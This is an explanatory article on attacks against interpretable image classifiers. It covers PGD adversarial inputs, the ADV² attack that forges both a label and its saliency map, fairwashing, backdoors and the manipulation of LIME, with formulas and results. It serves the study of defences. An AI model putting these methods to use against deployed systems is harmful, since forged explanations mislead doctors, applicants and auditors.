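# Security of Interpretable Deep Learning Systems: How Adding an Explanation to a Classifier Creates New Targets for Attack

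## What is an interpretable deep learning system, and why was it expected to be safer?

An interpretable deep learning system pairs a neural network that classifies inputs with a second component that shows which parts of an input mattered for each prediction. Such systems exist because modern neural networks don't explain their predictions. Training adjusts a network's very large number of numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples, but nobody can tell from those parameters why a particular photograph was classified as a tumour. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, argues that this opacity matters most where a prediction has serious consequences for someone. In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act both call for explanations of automated decisions.

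Skin cancer screening is a typical case. In the 2018 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, entrants built models to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) later used one winning model, built around the image network ResNet, as a test case in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, the first systematic study of the security of interpretable systems. The model reached a weighted accuracy of 82.27% on images held back from training, so a doctor has good reason to want more than a label. A dermatologist might receive the label "melanoma" with a copy of the photograph under a coloured overlay. She has some reason to take the label seriously if the colour sits on the irregular border of the lesion, and a reason to distrust it if the colour sits on a hair at the edge of the frame.

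The classifier $f$ assigns an input $x$ to one of a fixed set of classes, $f(x) = c$. The explainer $g$ produces the overlay, or attribution map, $m = g(x; f)$, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Each entry $m[i]$ is a score for how important the $i$-th input feature, here a pixel, is to the prediction.

People can inspect a linear regression or a decision tree directly, without a separate explainer, as Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security. Neural networks need a post-hoc explanation, which is computed for an already trained model without changing it. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on post-hoc methods because they leave the classifier, and so its accuracy, unchanged. But the explanation comes from a second computation with its own assumptions, and nothing in the set-up guarantees its faithfulness, which is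 how well it reflects what the classifier computed.

### Adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

Neural classifiers can be attacked even when they give no explanations. A small, carefully chosen change to an image can make the classifier give a wrong answer, even though a person sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial input. The attacker has a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Under the most common measure, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular class, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class. They also distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see outputs. A targeted white-box attack might make the skin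 classifier label a melanoma as a harmless mole, in a photograph that looks unchanged to the doctor.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find such inputs. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it comes from the paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and it has since become the standard benchmark for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The attacker picks a target class $c_t$ and a loss $\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}$, a number that is small when the classifier gives $c_t$ a high probability. The negative logarithm of that probability will do. Starting from the clean image $x_\circ$, the attacker repeats the step

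$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x^{(i)}), c_t)\big)\Big).$$

In the formula, the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value rises, and sgn keeps only the sign of that rate. The attacker moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, four upward steps would take it to 0.54, but the projection holds it at 0.53. In the untargeted version, the minus sign becomes a plus and the true class replaces $c_t$, so each step makes the correct answer less likely.

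This attack hardly ever fails against an undefended network. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that a ResNet classifier had labelled correctly, picked a random wrong class as the target for each, and ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded every time, and the classifier's confidence in the wrong class rounded to 1.0, so a doctor checking for low confidence would not notice the error.

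### Four families of explainer

Zhang and colleagues sort post-hoc explainers into four families by where they get their information, and use one well-known method to represent each family.

Gradient saliency (GRAD) is the simplest. In a linear function, the size of a feature's coefficient measures how much the feature matters. A neural network is far from linear, but close to any one image it behaves roughly as if it were, and the coefficients of that approximation are the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore proposed the map

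$$m = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. For colour images they took the largest value across the colour channels. The whole map costs one backward pass through the network. It ranks pixels by how little one would need to change them to move the score, which is very nearly what an attacker wants to know. Liu and colleagues make the connection explicit: with the usual loss, the gradient that an attacker follows is the gradient of $f_c$ multiplied by $-1/f_c$, so the attack direction is the explanation with its sign reversed.

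A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, belongs to the same family. It starts from a neutral baseline $\bar{x}$, for images usually an all-black picture, and accumulates gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

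$$m[i] = (x[i] - \bar{x}[i]) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x[i]}\, dt.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

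Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while a rival method from the economics of cost sharing assigns 1/2 to each variable. Both answers satisfy completeness, and the researchers concede that preferring either seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was unique in certain respects, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples. The choice of method matters to the dermatologist because she looks at how the output is divided between pixels.

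Class activation mapping (CAM) draws on the inside of the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In networks of a suitable design, the classifier then reduces each grid to a single number by averaging and adds these numbers up with learned weights to get the score for a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that one can apply the same weights before the averaging, position by position:

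$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j].$$

Here $a_k[i,j]$ is the value of grid $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is its weight for class $c$. Up to a constant factor, the entries of the map add up to the class score. The grids are small, 14 by 14 in two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted, so the enlarged map shows only a blurry region. The map depends on the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below. The method needs the averaging layer, and Zhou and colleagues had to remove other layers from several networks to add it, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. A successor, Grad-CAM, gets its weights from gradients and does not need the averaging layer. Noppel counted 36,871 citations of the Grad-CAM paper in February 2026, which makes the method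 a natural target for research on attacks on explanations.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to draw the map, a method that Zhang and colleagues abbreviate to RTS. Dabkowski and Gal start from two ideas of what an important region is: the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. A good mask $m$ should do both jobs, so they look for the mask that minimises

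$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{AV}(m) - \log p_{\mathrm{keep}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\mathrm{rest}}^{\,\lambda_4}.$$

$p_{\mathrm{keep}} = f_c(\phi(x; m))$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ when given only the region that the mask keeps, and $p_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is the same probability when given only the rest of the image. The operation $\phi(x; m)$ keeps the image where $m$ is near 1 and substitutes a blur or random colour and noise elsewhere. TV penalises ragged masks and AV penalises large ones. The third term rewards masks whose kept region still lets the classifier recognise the class, and the fourth penalises masks that leave recognisable evidence outside that region. The $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. Solving this for a single image normally takes more than 100 iterations, so Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network on 250,000 images to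 output a good mask in a single pass, at over a hundred images per second. After training, the masking network no longer has access to the classifier, so a doctor making a diagnosis would be looking at the masking network's prediction of which parts of the image the classifier relies on.

The fourth method, MASK, runs a search afresh for every image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete, for instance by blurring) and solve

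$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert 1 - m\rVert_1 + f_c(\phi(x; m)).$$

The first term penalizes each deleted pixel, and the second is the class's score after the deletion. The solution deletes as little as possible while greatly lowering that score, and the deleted region is the explanation. Anyone can check the explanation by editing the picture. For an image of chocolate sauce, the method selected the spoon, though one might have expected the jar. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each separately and found that blurring the spoon lowered the score more, possibly because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

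Such a search resembles an attack, since both alter an image to change a prediction. Fong and Vedaldi found that their plain objective tends to produce finely structured masks that fool the classifier without removing the object, and Dabkowski and Gal describe the same problem. Both pairs added smoothness penalties to suppress such masks. Two of the four families of explainers therefore needed protection against adversarial artefacts before any attacker was involved.

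### The argument for safety

An adversarial photograph of a melanoma still looks like a melanoma to a dermatologist, but the classifier labels it a harmless mole. If the explainer marks the parts of the image that led to that label, the overlay should look odd, and the dermatologist should notice. Zhang and colleagues write that involving a human in the decision creates a "sense of security."

Noppel describes two cases that supported this belief, though neither involved an attacker. In the first, Lapuschkin and colleagues used explanations to discover that an image classifier was right for the wrong reason, as it recognised horses by the watermark of a photographer who specialised in them. In the second, 410 people picked mushrooms in a virtual forest and decided, with advice from an AI app, whether to eat them. Those who also saw Grad-CAM maps trusted the app more appropriately.

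Fong and Vedaldi supplied early evidence that explanations could help detect attacks. They made adversarial images with a simple gradient attack and found that the MASK explanations for these images looked abnormal next to those for natural images. They then trained a small network to tell clean images from adversarial ones by the heatmap alone. Trained on 4,000 heatmaps and validated on 1,000, it was right 93.6% of the time, far better than with heatmaps from the other explainers they tried. When they deleted the marked region from the adversarial images, the classifier returned to its original label in about 41% of 5,000 cases. At least in those cases, the mask seems to have found the part of the image on which the attack depended.

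Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect by comparing the map of each clean image with the map of its PGD version. They used intersection over union, the overlap of two highlighted regions divided by their combined area, and counted anything above 0.5 as a plausible match. The average was 0.21 for MASK and 0.29 for RTS, so ordinary attacks do shift these maps a long way. Gradient saliency maps changed less, by an average of 0.10 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for CAM and RTS and 0.28 for MASK.

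These numbers are good evidence that the maps change, but weaker evidence that a doctor would notice. Zhang and colleagues call the PGD images "easily identifiable" from their maps, but they judged this themselves with the clean map alongside. The dermatologist has one photograph and one map, so she has to know from experience what a normal map looks like. Fong and Vedaldi's detector was closer to her position, though it learned from thousands of labelled examples. Researchers in the field rarely checked with users. Nadeem and colleagues found that 58% of the security studies they reviewed used explanations to support users' decisions, but user studies took place in only 14% of cases. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether people do catch attacks this way.

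The argument also assumes that the map is faithful. If it isn't, a bad explainer may produce an odd map, or a reassuring one that is no evidence the classifier is sound. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell the model's errors from the attribution method's. There were early reasons to doubt that explainers are faithful. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which some explainers barely responded to changes in the network they were supposed to explain, and other work in which shifting the input by a constant changed the explanation considerably without affecting the network.

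Even a faithful map can reveal an attack only if the attack visibly changes the map, which may not happen. The map shows which parts of the image the classifier relied on, but not how it interpreted them. A classifier that calls a lesion a mole may well rely on the same patch of skin it would have used to call it a melanoma. The map would then highlight the lesion in both cases, and the doctor would see nothing wrong with it.

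The most important assumption for security is that the attacker ignores the explainer. The PGD update rule includes the classifier $f$ and the target class $c_t$, but not the explainer $g$. The attacks in these experiments produced odd maps as a by-product because they were not designed to avoid them. But a white-box attacker who knows $g$ can compute the map for every candidate image and add a second term to the loss that penalises suspicious maps, which is how Zhang and colleagues built their joint attack, ADV². Noppel warns that an explanation that can be forged this way may leave a system more vulnerable than no explanation at all, because an operator who sees a plausible map may accept it without scrutiny.

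## What does adding an explanation give an attacker that a bare classifier does not?

A bare classifier outputs a label, usually with a probability, and anyone who wants to do harm through it has to change that label. An explainer adds to the attack surface, the places where an attacker can interfere with a system or learn something from it, most obviously by producing a second, much larger output. The skin classifier sorts photographs into seven diseases, so it can give only six wrong labels for any photograph. An attribution map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 scores, and an attacker may want to change any of them.

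People also act on the map. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer et al., 2025), a survey of more than 70 publications, describes a radiologist who uses the highlighted region of a CT scan to decide where to take a biopsy. If an attacker moves the highlight, the needle may go into the wrong tissue even though the classifier has correctly called the scan malignant. A bare classifier produces no map, so an attacker could not misdirect the biopsy this way.

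The map also gives an attacker information about the system. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker who learns from explanations which features matter most can design better attacks on the prediction. Explanations can also help an attacker copy the model or learn about its training data. Pachl and colleagues treat such uses as one half of the attack surface and attacks on the explanations themselves as the other.

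### Doesn't a second component make the attacker's job harder?

For an attacker who wants a wrong label, there is a good argument that an explainer can only get in the way. Let $A$ be the set of images within the perturbation budget of a clean photograph that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class $c_t$. An attacker who also wants the explainer to produce a particular map $m_t$ has to find an image in the set

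$$B = \{x \in A : g(x; f) \approx m_t\}.$$

Every image in $B$ is also in $A$, so $B$ cannot be the larger set. Zhang and colleagues set up their attack this way, requiring a single altered image to produce both the wrong class and the chosen map. A post-hoc explainer doesn't change $f$, so adding one leaves $A$ the same. A hospital that adds maps to its classifier therefore creates no new misclassified photographs, and it gives the dermatologist a chance to catch some of the existing ones.

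This is correct, but it counts images that fool the classifier, and patients are harmed when a doctor accepts a wrong label. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs so that the classifier mislabels all of them. A dermatologist who sees only the labels checks every lesion herself and accepts 40 of the wrong labels. The hospital then adds explanation maps. The attacker manages a convincing map for 80 of the photographs, and the dermatologist accepts 70% of those labels. She accepts 10% of the other 20, which come with odd maps. In total she accepts 58 wrong labels, even though the attacker fooled both components less often than the classifier alone. If the convincing maps had left her as careful as before, she would have accepted 34, fewer than the 40 she accepted without maps.

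More generally, the explainer does net harm against such an attacker when

$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b > a_0,$$

where $s$ is the share of altered images with a convincing map, $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the reviewer accepts wrong labels with convincing and with odd maps, and $a_0$ is the rate without any map. Attackers who can choose what to submit will throw away the images with odd maps. Then $s$ is 1, and it only matters whether $a$ is greater than $a_0$, that is, whether reviewers accept a wrong label more readily when its map looks right. Noppel's warning about operators who accept plausible explanations without scrutiny amounts to the claim that they do. It is a claim about people, so measuring how closely a forged map resembles a clean one cannot settle it.

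The counter-argument also doesn't cover attackers who don't want a wrong label. For example, the altered CT scan in the biopsy case is not in $A$.

### What the attacker wants

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) classifies attacks by what the attacker does to the prediction and to the explanation.

| Aim | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
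| Prediction-only | change | ignore |
| Explanation-preserving | change | keep |
| Prediction-preserving | keep | change |
| Dual | change | change |

An input that changes neither the label nor the explanation is not an attack. In his dissertation, Noppel adds explanation-only attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular explanation map and doesn't care about the label.

An explanation-preserving attack on the skin clinic would change "melanoma" to "harmless mole" while the colour stays on the lesion, where it was for the clean photograph. The biopsy case is a prediction-preserving attack, and checking the diagnosis again would not reveal it, because the diagnosis is correct. Pachl and colleagues' example of a bank's fraud detector illustrates a dual attack. The attacker gets the system to label a fraudulent transaction as legitimate and also changes the explanation so that the activity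 looks normal, because the original explanation would point the analyst to whatever made the transaction suspicious.

Because these aims differ, a defence that keeps the map the same under small changes to the input hinders the attacker in the biopsy case but helps the one in the skin clinic.

Attacks that change the map can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the distance between the map and a fixed target $m_t$. Some targets, such as a map with zeros everywhere, may be unreachable. Noppel and Wressnegger note that using the clean map of another photograph as the target guarantees a plausible result. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any map that is far from the clean one. One version removes the importance of the $k$ most important features, regardless of which other features gain importance.

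In a semi-targeted attack, the target map depends on the input. The attacker applies some function $\mu$ to the clean map and aims for $\mu(g(x; f))$. The function might invert the map, so that important regions look unimportant. In a more practical case, the attacker can alter only a small patch of the image. The patch has to cause the wrong prediction, so an accurate map would highlight it and reveal the attack. The attacker therefore suppresses the patch's importance in the map and leaves the rest intact. For a single image, this is the same as a targeted attack, because one clean map gives only one target. The distinction matters when the same manipulation has to work on thousands of inputs.

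### Where the attacker gets in

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three points of access: the input, the model and the whole system.

Attackers with access to the input either create it themselves or intercept it on its way to the classifier. A perturbation budget usually limits how much they can change it, but they need not have seen the picture beforehand. Noppel gives the example of someone who tampers with sensors in the supply chain so that the sensors add a certain pattern on demand. The pattern has to work on any picture the sensor takes, which is much harder than fooling the system once.

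Attackers with access to the model can change its parameters or replace it with a different network. The result has to pass the buyer's tests, and Noppel and Wressnegger describe two standards for this. The manipulated model may need to be about as accurate as an honest one, or it may need to give the same answers as the original, including the mistakes. The second standard is stricter, because two models that each classify 82 of 100 photographs correctly may be wrong about entirely different ones and so disagree on 36. Noppel thinks accuracy is the more reasonable measure in most cases, but matching the original's answers matters when an attacker replaces a model that people already use, since they might notice a change in its behaviour.

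An attacker with access to the whole system can deceive people most directly. Suppose a bank's credit model discriminates against some applicants. Noppel and Wressnegger describe how the bank could train unbiased substitute models and show each applicant an explanation from the substitute whose prediction is closest to the real model's. The biased model would still make the decisions. Researchers call this fairwashing. Here the attacker is the operator, and the victim is the applicant or the auditor.

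Noppel's dissertation adds the training data as a fourth point of access. Neither an attacker who poisons the data nor one who operates the system is strictly stronger, because the first may never access the running system and the second may be unable to access training data that someone else holds.

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) sort attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. Backdoors need both, because the attacker first plants a hidden reaction in the model and later activates it with a trigger in the input. They call a backdoor that changes the prediction but keeps the explanation a "full disguise", and one that changes both a "red herring". Noppel and Wressnegger call these explanation-preserving and dual attacks, respectively.

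### What can fool someone who sees the input, the label and the map?

In the usual definition of an adversarial input, a person sees only the picture. Vadillo and colleagues consider what happens when that person also sees the model's output. They compare the model's label $f(x)$, the person's judgement $h(x)$ and the true class $y$. An ordinary attack changes a picture on which all three agree so that $f(x) \neq h(x) = y$. But a doctor who sees the wrong label can overrule it. The attack does damage only if nobody can intervene in time, as when a self-driving car misreads a traffic sign and the driver takes the wheel too late.

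Other attacks become possible because a person is involved. Suppose a doctor misreads a difficult scan and the model classifies it correctly. An attacker who makes the model agree with her removes the disagreement that might have made her look again. Vadillo and colleagues call this "human error confirmation". It works with labels alone, but an explanation map that seems to support her reading could make the attack more persuasive.

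An explanation gives an attacker a second output to falsify. The attacker can leave the label correct and change only the explanation. A bank might then rightly refuse a loan but give the applicant the wrong reason, so that he spends a year fixing something that had no bearing on the decision. An attacker could also make the model cite the applicant's religion, to make an honest bank look bigoted. If the label is wrong, the explanation may support it, which Vadillo and colleagues regard as the most direct extension of adversarial inputs to explainable models. If the explanation fits the true class instead, a careful reader could notice that it doesn't match the label, unless it is vague enough to fit both classes. An explanation that fits neither class is the hardest to pass off as genuine.

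How convincing a forged explanation must be depends on who reads it. Where nobody has time to look, as in mass content filtering, the attacker can ignore the explanation. A user with no expertise will accept almost any explanation. In Vadillo and colleagues' skin cancer example, a user with some knowledge cannot make the diagnosis but may know that the dark spots matter, so the explanation map has to highlight them. An expert will notice a plainly wrong label, so the attacker can succeed only with an ambiguous input. If a photograph shows two objects, for example, the attacker might make the system name and highlight the less prominent one, so that the label is wrong but defensible.

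Vadillo and colleagues argue for this framework from cases and did not test it with users. The framework also treats experts as safe partly by definition, since it describes a user with high expertise as someone who will realise that the output is wrong. Real dermatologists are experts, yet they often see ambiguous lesions. A map that covers the lesion suits either label, so the attacker gets an ambiguous explanation without extra effort.

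### What the attacker has to know

According to Pachl and colleagues, most published attacks on explanations assume a white-box attacker who knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. They consider developers and malicious insiders best placed to carry out these attacks. The explanation method is probably the easiest of the three to find out. Anyone who has the classifier's parameters can also compute its gradient saliency or CAM maps, but an attacker on RTS needs the masking network's parameters as well.

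The assumption is realistic when a hospital uses a model that anyone can download, or when the attacker supplied the model. Noppel mentions people who publish or sell a manipulated model, companies that train models as a service, and intruders who replace a model already in use. The assumption is least realistic for an attacker who can only upload photographs and look at the results.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the white-box setting "conservative and realistic". It is conservative because a designer who wants assurance should plan for an attacker who knows everything. They argue that it is realistic because an attacker can build surrogates. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can query a classifier $f$ and train an imitation $f'$ on its outputs. The attacker can then derive an imitation explainer $g'$ from $f'$ and run the white-box attack on the pair. But the altered photograph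 still has to fool the real classifier and the real explainer, and Zhang and colleagues left such black-box attacks to later work. Baniecki and Biecek report that other researchers later manipulated explanations without access to the model. A successful white-box attack therefore proves that someone can forge the map, but finding out how many people could do so requires further experiments.

In this literature, "white-box" and "black-box" can also describe the explainer's access to the classifier, regardless of what the attacker knows. A white-box explanation method uses the classifier's parameters or internal activations, as gradient saliency and CAM do, while a black-box method uses only its inputs and outputs. LIME is the best-known black-box method. It divides an image into patches, greys out different combinations of them, records the classifier's probability for each altered copy, and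 fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation.

A black-box explainer such as LIME can be attacked through the model it explains, even though it has no gradients of its own for an attacker to follow. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* describes one such attack, Makrut, developed by the security research group intellisec. The attacker manipulates the model so that its probabilities change but the predicted class does not. If the probability of "melanoma" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the label stays the same, but LIME fits its linear model to different numbers. With attacks of this kind, the researchers made LIME's explanations uninformative for an entire model, hid the features on which an unfair model relied, and produced an explanation of their choice whenever a trigger appeared in the input.

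## How can one altered input fool both the classifier and its explanation?

One altered image can fool both the classifier and the explainer because they compute their outputs from the same pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can slightly change every one of them. Ordinary PGD makes these changes to alter the label, without controlling the attribution map. ADV², a joint attack that Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020, controls both the label and the map.

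### The optimisation problem

The attacker starts from a clean photograph $x_\circ$ and wants a new image $x$ that the classifier assigns to the target class $c_t$, that gives the target map $m_t$, and that looks the same as the original. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_x \; \Delta(x, x_\circ) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = c_t, \quad g(x; f) = m_t,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much the image has changed. Both constraints are highly non-linear in the pixels, which makes the problem very hard to solve in this form. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the size of the change in advance and penalise the image for missing its targets:

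$$\min_x \; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}(g(x; f), m_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(x, x_\circ) \le \varepsilon.$$

The prediction loss $\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}$, taken from PGD, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the target class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

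The explanation loss is $\ell_{\mathrm{int}} = \lVert g(x; f) - m_t \rVert_2^2$. To compute it, the attacker subtracts the target map $m_t$ from the current map $g(x; f)$, squares the difference at each pixel and adds up the squares. Because of the squaring, one pixel that is off by 0.5 adds as much to the loss as 25 pixels that are each off by 0.1. This suits the attacker, since a reviewer is more likely to notice a bright spot in the wrong place than small errors spread across the map.

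$\Delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the main experiments the budget $\varepsilon$ was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much certainty about the label the attacker will give up for a better map. Suppose one candidate image has a target-class probability of 0.99 and an explanation loss of 5, and another has a probability of 0.80 and an explanation loss of 1. Their prediction losses are 0.01 and 0.22. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the total losses are 0.06 and 0.23, so the attacker prefers the first image. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 0.51 and 0.32, so the attacker prefers the second. The classifier gives the wrong label in both cases, so the attacker loses little by accepting the lower probability.

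In the main experiments, the target map was the clean photograph's own map, which makes ADV² an explanation-preserving attack. The same formula works with any other map, and Zhang and colleagues also used it for dual attacks with randomly chosen targets. Even preserving the map takes some work, because the explainer always explains the current label. The overlay shows the evidence for "melanoma" before the attack and the evidence for "harmless mole" afterwards, so the attacker has to make the second map look like the first.

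The attacker runs PGD on the joint loss instead of the prediction loss. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to run PGD on the prediction loss alone for a few hundred steps before adding the explanation loss. The attacker first finds an image that the classifier mislabels, then searches nearby images for one that also produces the desired map.

### What each explainer requires of the attacker

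To follow the gradient of the joint loss, the attacker has to know how the explanation map changes when a pixel changes. This is harder to work out for some explainers than for others.

Class activation mapping is the simplest case. The map is a weighted sum of grids from the classifier's last convolutional layer, so Zhang and colleagues treat the explainer as a neural network made up of the classifier's layers up to that point and the class weights. Standard software can differentiate this network with respect to its input, so PGD on the joint loss works without modification. The map is also coarse. ResNet-50 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so the final grids measure 7 by 7, and the attacker has to steer only 49 values, which the software enlarges into an overlay. On Grad-CAM, the same attack produced the wrong label every time, and the average difference from the clean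 map was 0.07 per pixel, compared with 0.22 for plain PGD.

A gradient saliency map consists of first derivatives of the class score, so an attacker who wants to change the map needs second derivatives. In networks built from ReLU units, these are zero almost everywhere, because each ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1 and the network is therefore piecewise linear. For example, the function $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.2)$ has a slope of 3 for every $x$ above 0.2, so the saliency value is 3 whether $x$ is 0.50 or 0.49. The derivative of that value is 0, so it doesn't show an attacker who wants to lower the value which way to move $x$, even though the value would drop to 0 as soon as $x$ fell below 0.2.

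Zhang and colleagues get around this problem by replacing the ReLU's slope with a smooth curve when they compute gradients. For positive inputs the curve is $z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau}$, where $\tau$ is a small constant such as 0.0001. At $z = 0.1$ the curve gives 0.995, close to the true slope of 1, but it is still rising at a rate of about 0.1, so the attacker can calculate which way to change the input. The attacker uses the curve only in this calculation and leaves the hospital's classifier unchanged. The replacement worked much better than either the unmodified ReLU or a sigmoid, another common smooth curve. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to extend to other explainers that rely on gradients, though the only one they tested was plain gradient saliency.

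With RTS, the attacker also has to fool a second neural network. Dabkowski and Gal built this masking network on an encoder, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which turns the picture into a coarse grid of features. The next stage compares the features at each position with a learned code for the requested class and dims the positions that don't match. In 30% of training cases, they requested a class that was not in the picture, and the network could lower its loss in those cases only by returning an empty map.

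This design causes trouble for an attacker who fools only the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels an altered photograph of a beagle as a teapot, but the encoder's features still match a dog. The masking network has to mark a teapot in a picture without teapot features, so the result may be blank or scattered. This is probably why Zhang and colleagues found that the joint loss alone was often ineffective against RTS. They added a third term, $\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathrm{enc}(x), \mathrm{enc}(c_t))$, which measures how far the encoder's output for the altered image is from its output for the target class, so the image has to mislead the encoder as well as the classifier.

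MASK offers neither a formula nor a network to differentiate. Fong and Vedaldi run a new search for every image, by default with 300 steps, so the map is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_x \; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}(m_*(x), m_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_*(x) = \arg\min_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x).$$

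Here $\ell_{\mathrm{map}}$ is the quantity that MASK minimises, and the perturbation budget applies as before. Solving this exactly would require a complete new search after every change to the image, or 300,000 search steps per photograph for an attack of 1,000 steps.

ADV² instead alternates between the two problems, moving the mask slightly towards the optimum for the current image and then changing the image slightly. When changing the image, the attacker has to anticipate how the mask will change. Suppose the image $x$ and the mask $m$ are single numbers, and MASK minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(m - x)^2$, so the mask always ends up equal to $x$. Both are currently 0.8, and the attacker wants a mask of 0.2. If the attacker treats the current mask as fixed, the explanation loss $(m - 0.2)^2$ doesn't depend on $x$, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is zero.

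The attacker therefore calculates what the mask would be after one more search step, $m' = m - \xi(m - x)$, with a step size of, say, $\xi = 0.1$. This new mask does depend on $x$. The gradient of $(m' - 0.2)^2$ with respect to $x$ is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.12$, so the attacker lowers $x$, which lowers the mask in the next round. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a move with the follower's reply in mind. Their mathematical justification assumes smooth functions, which ReLU networks are not, so the evidence that the method works on real networks comes from the experiments.

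### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used two classifiers of different design, ResNet-50 (77.15% accurate) and DenseNet-169 (77.92%). For each, they again used 1,000 correctly labelled photographs and random target classes. Because forging the maps of a badly implemented explainer would prove little, they also checked all four explainers on a standard task, locating objects in photographs, and got results in line with published ones.

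The table gives the share of photographs that received the target label, and the average difference per pixel between the clean map and the map after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explainer | Target label, ResNet | Target label, DenseNet | Map difference, ResNet (PGD / ADV²) | Map difference, DenseNet (PGD / ADV²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% | 100% | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.05 |
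| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.26 / 0.02 |

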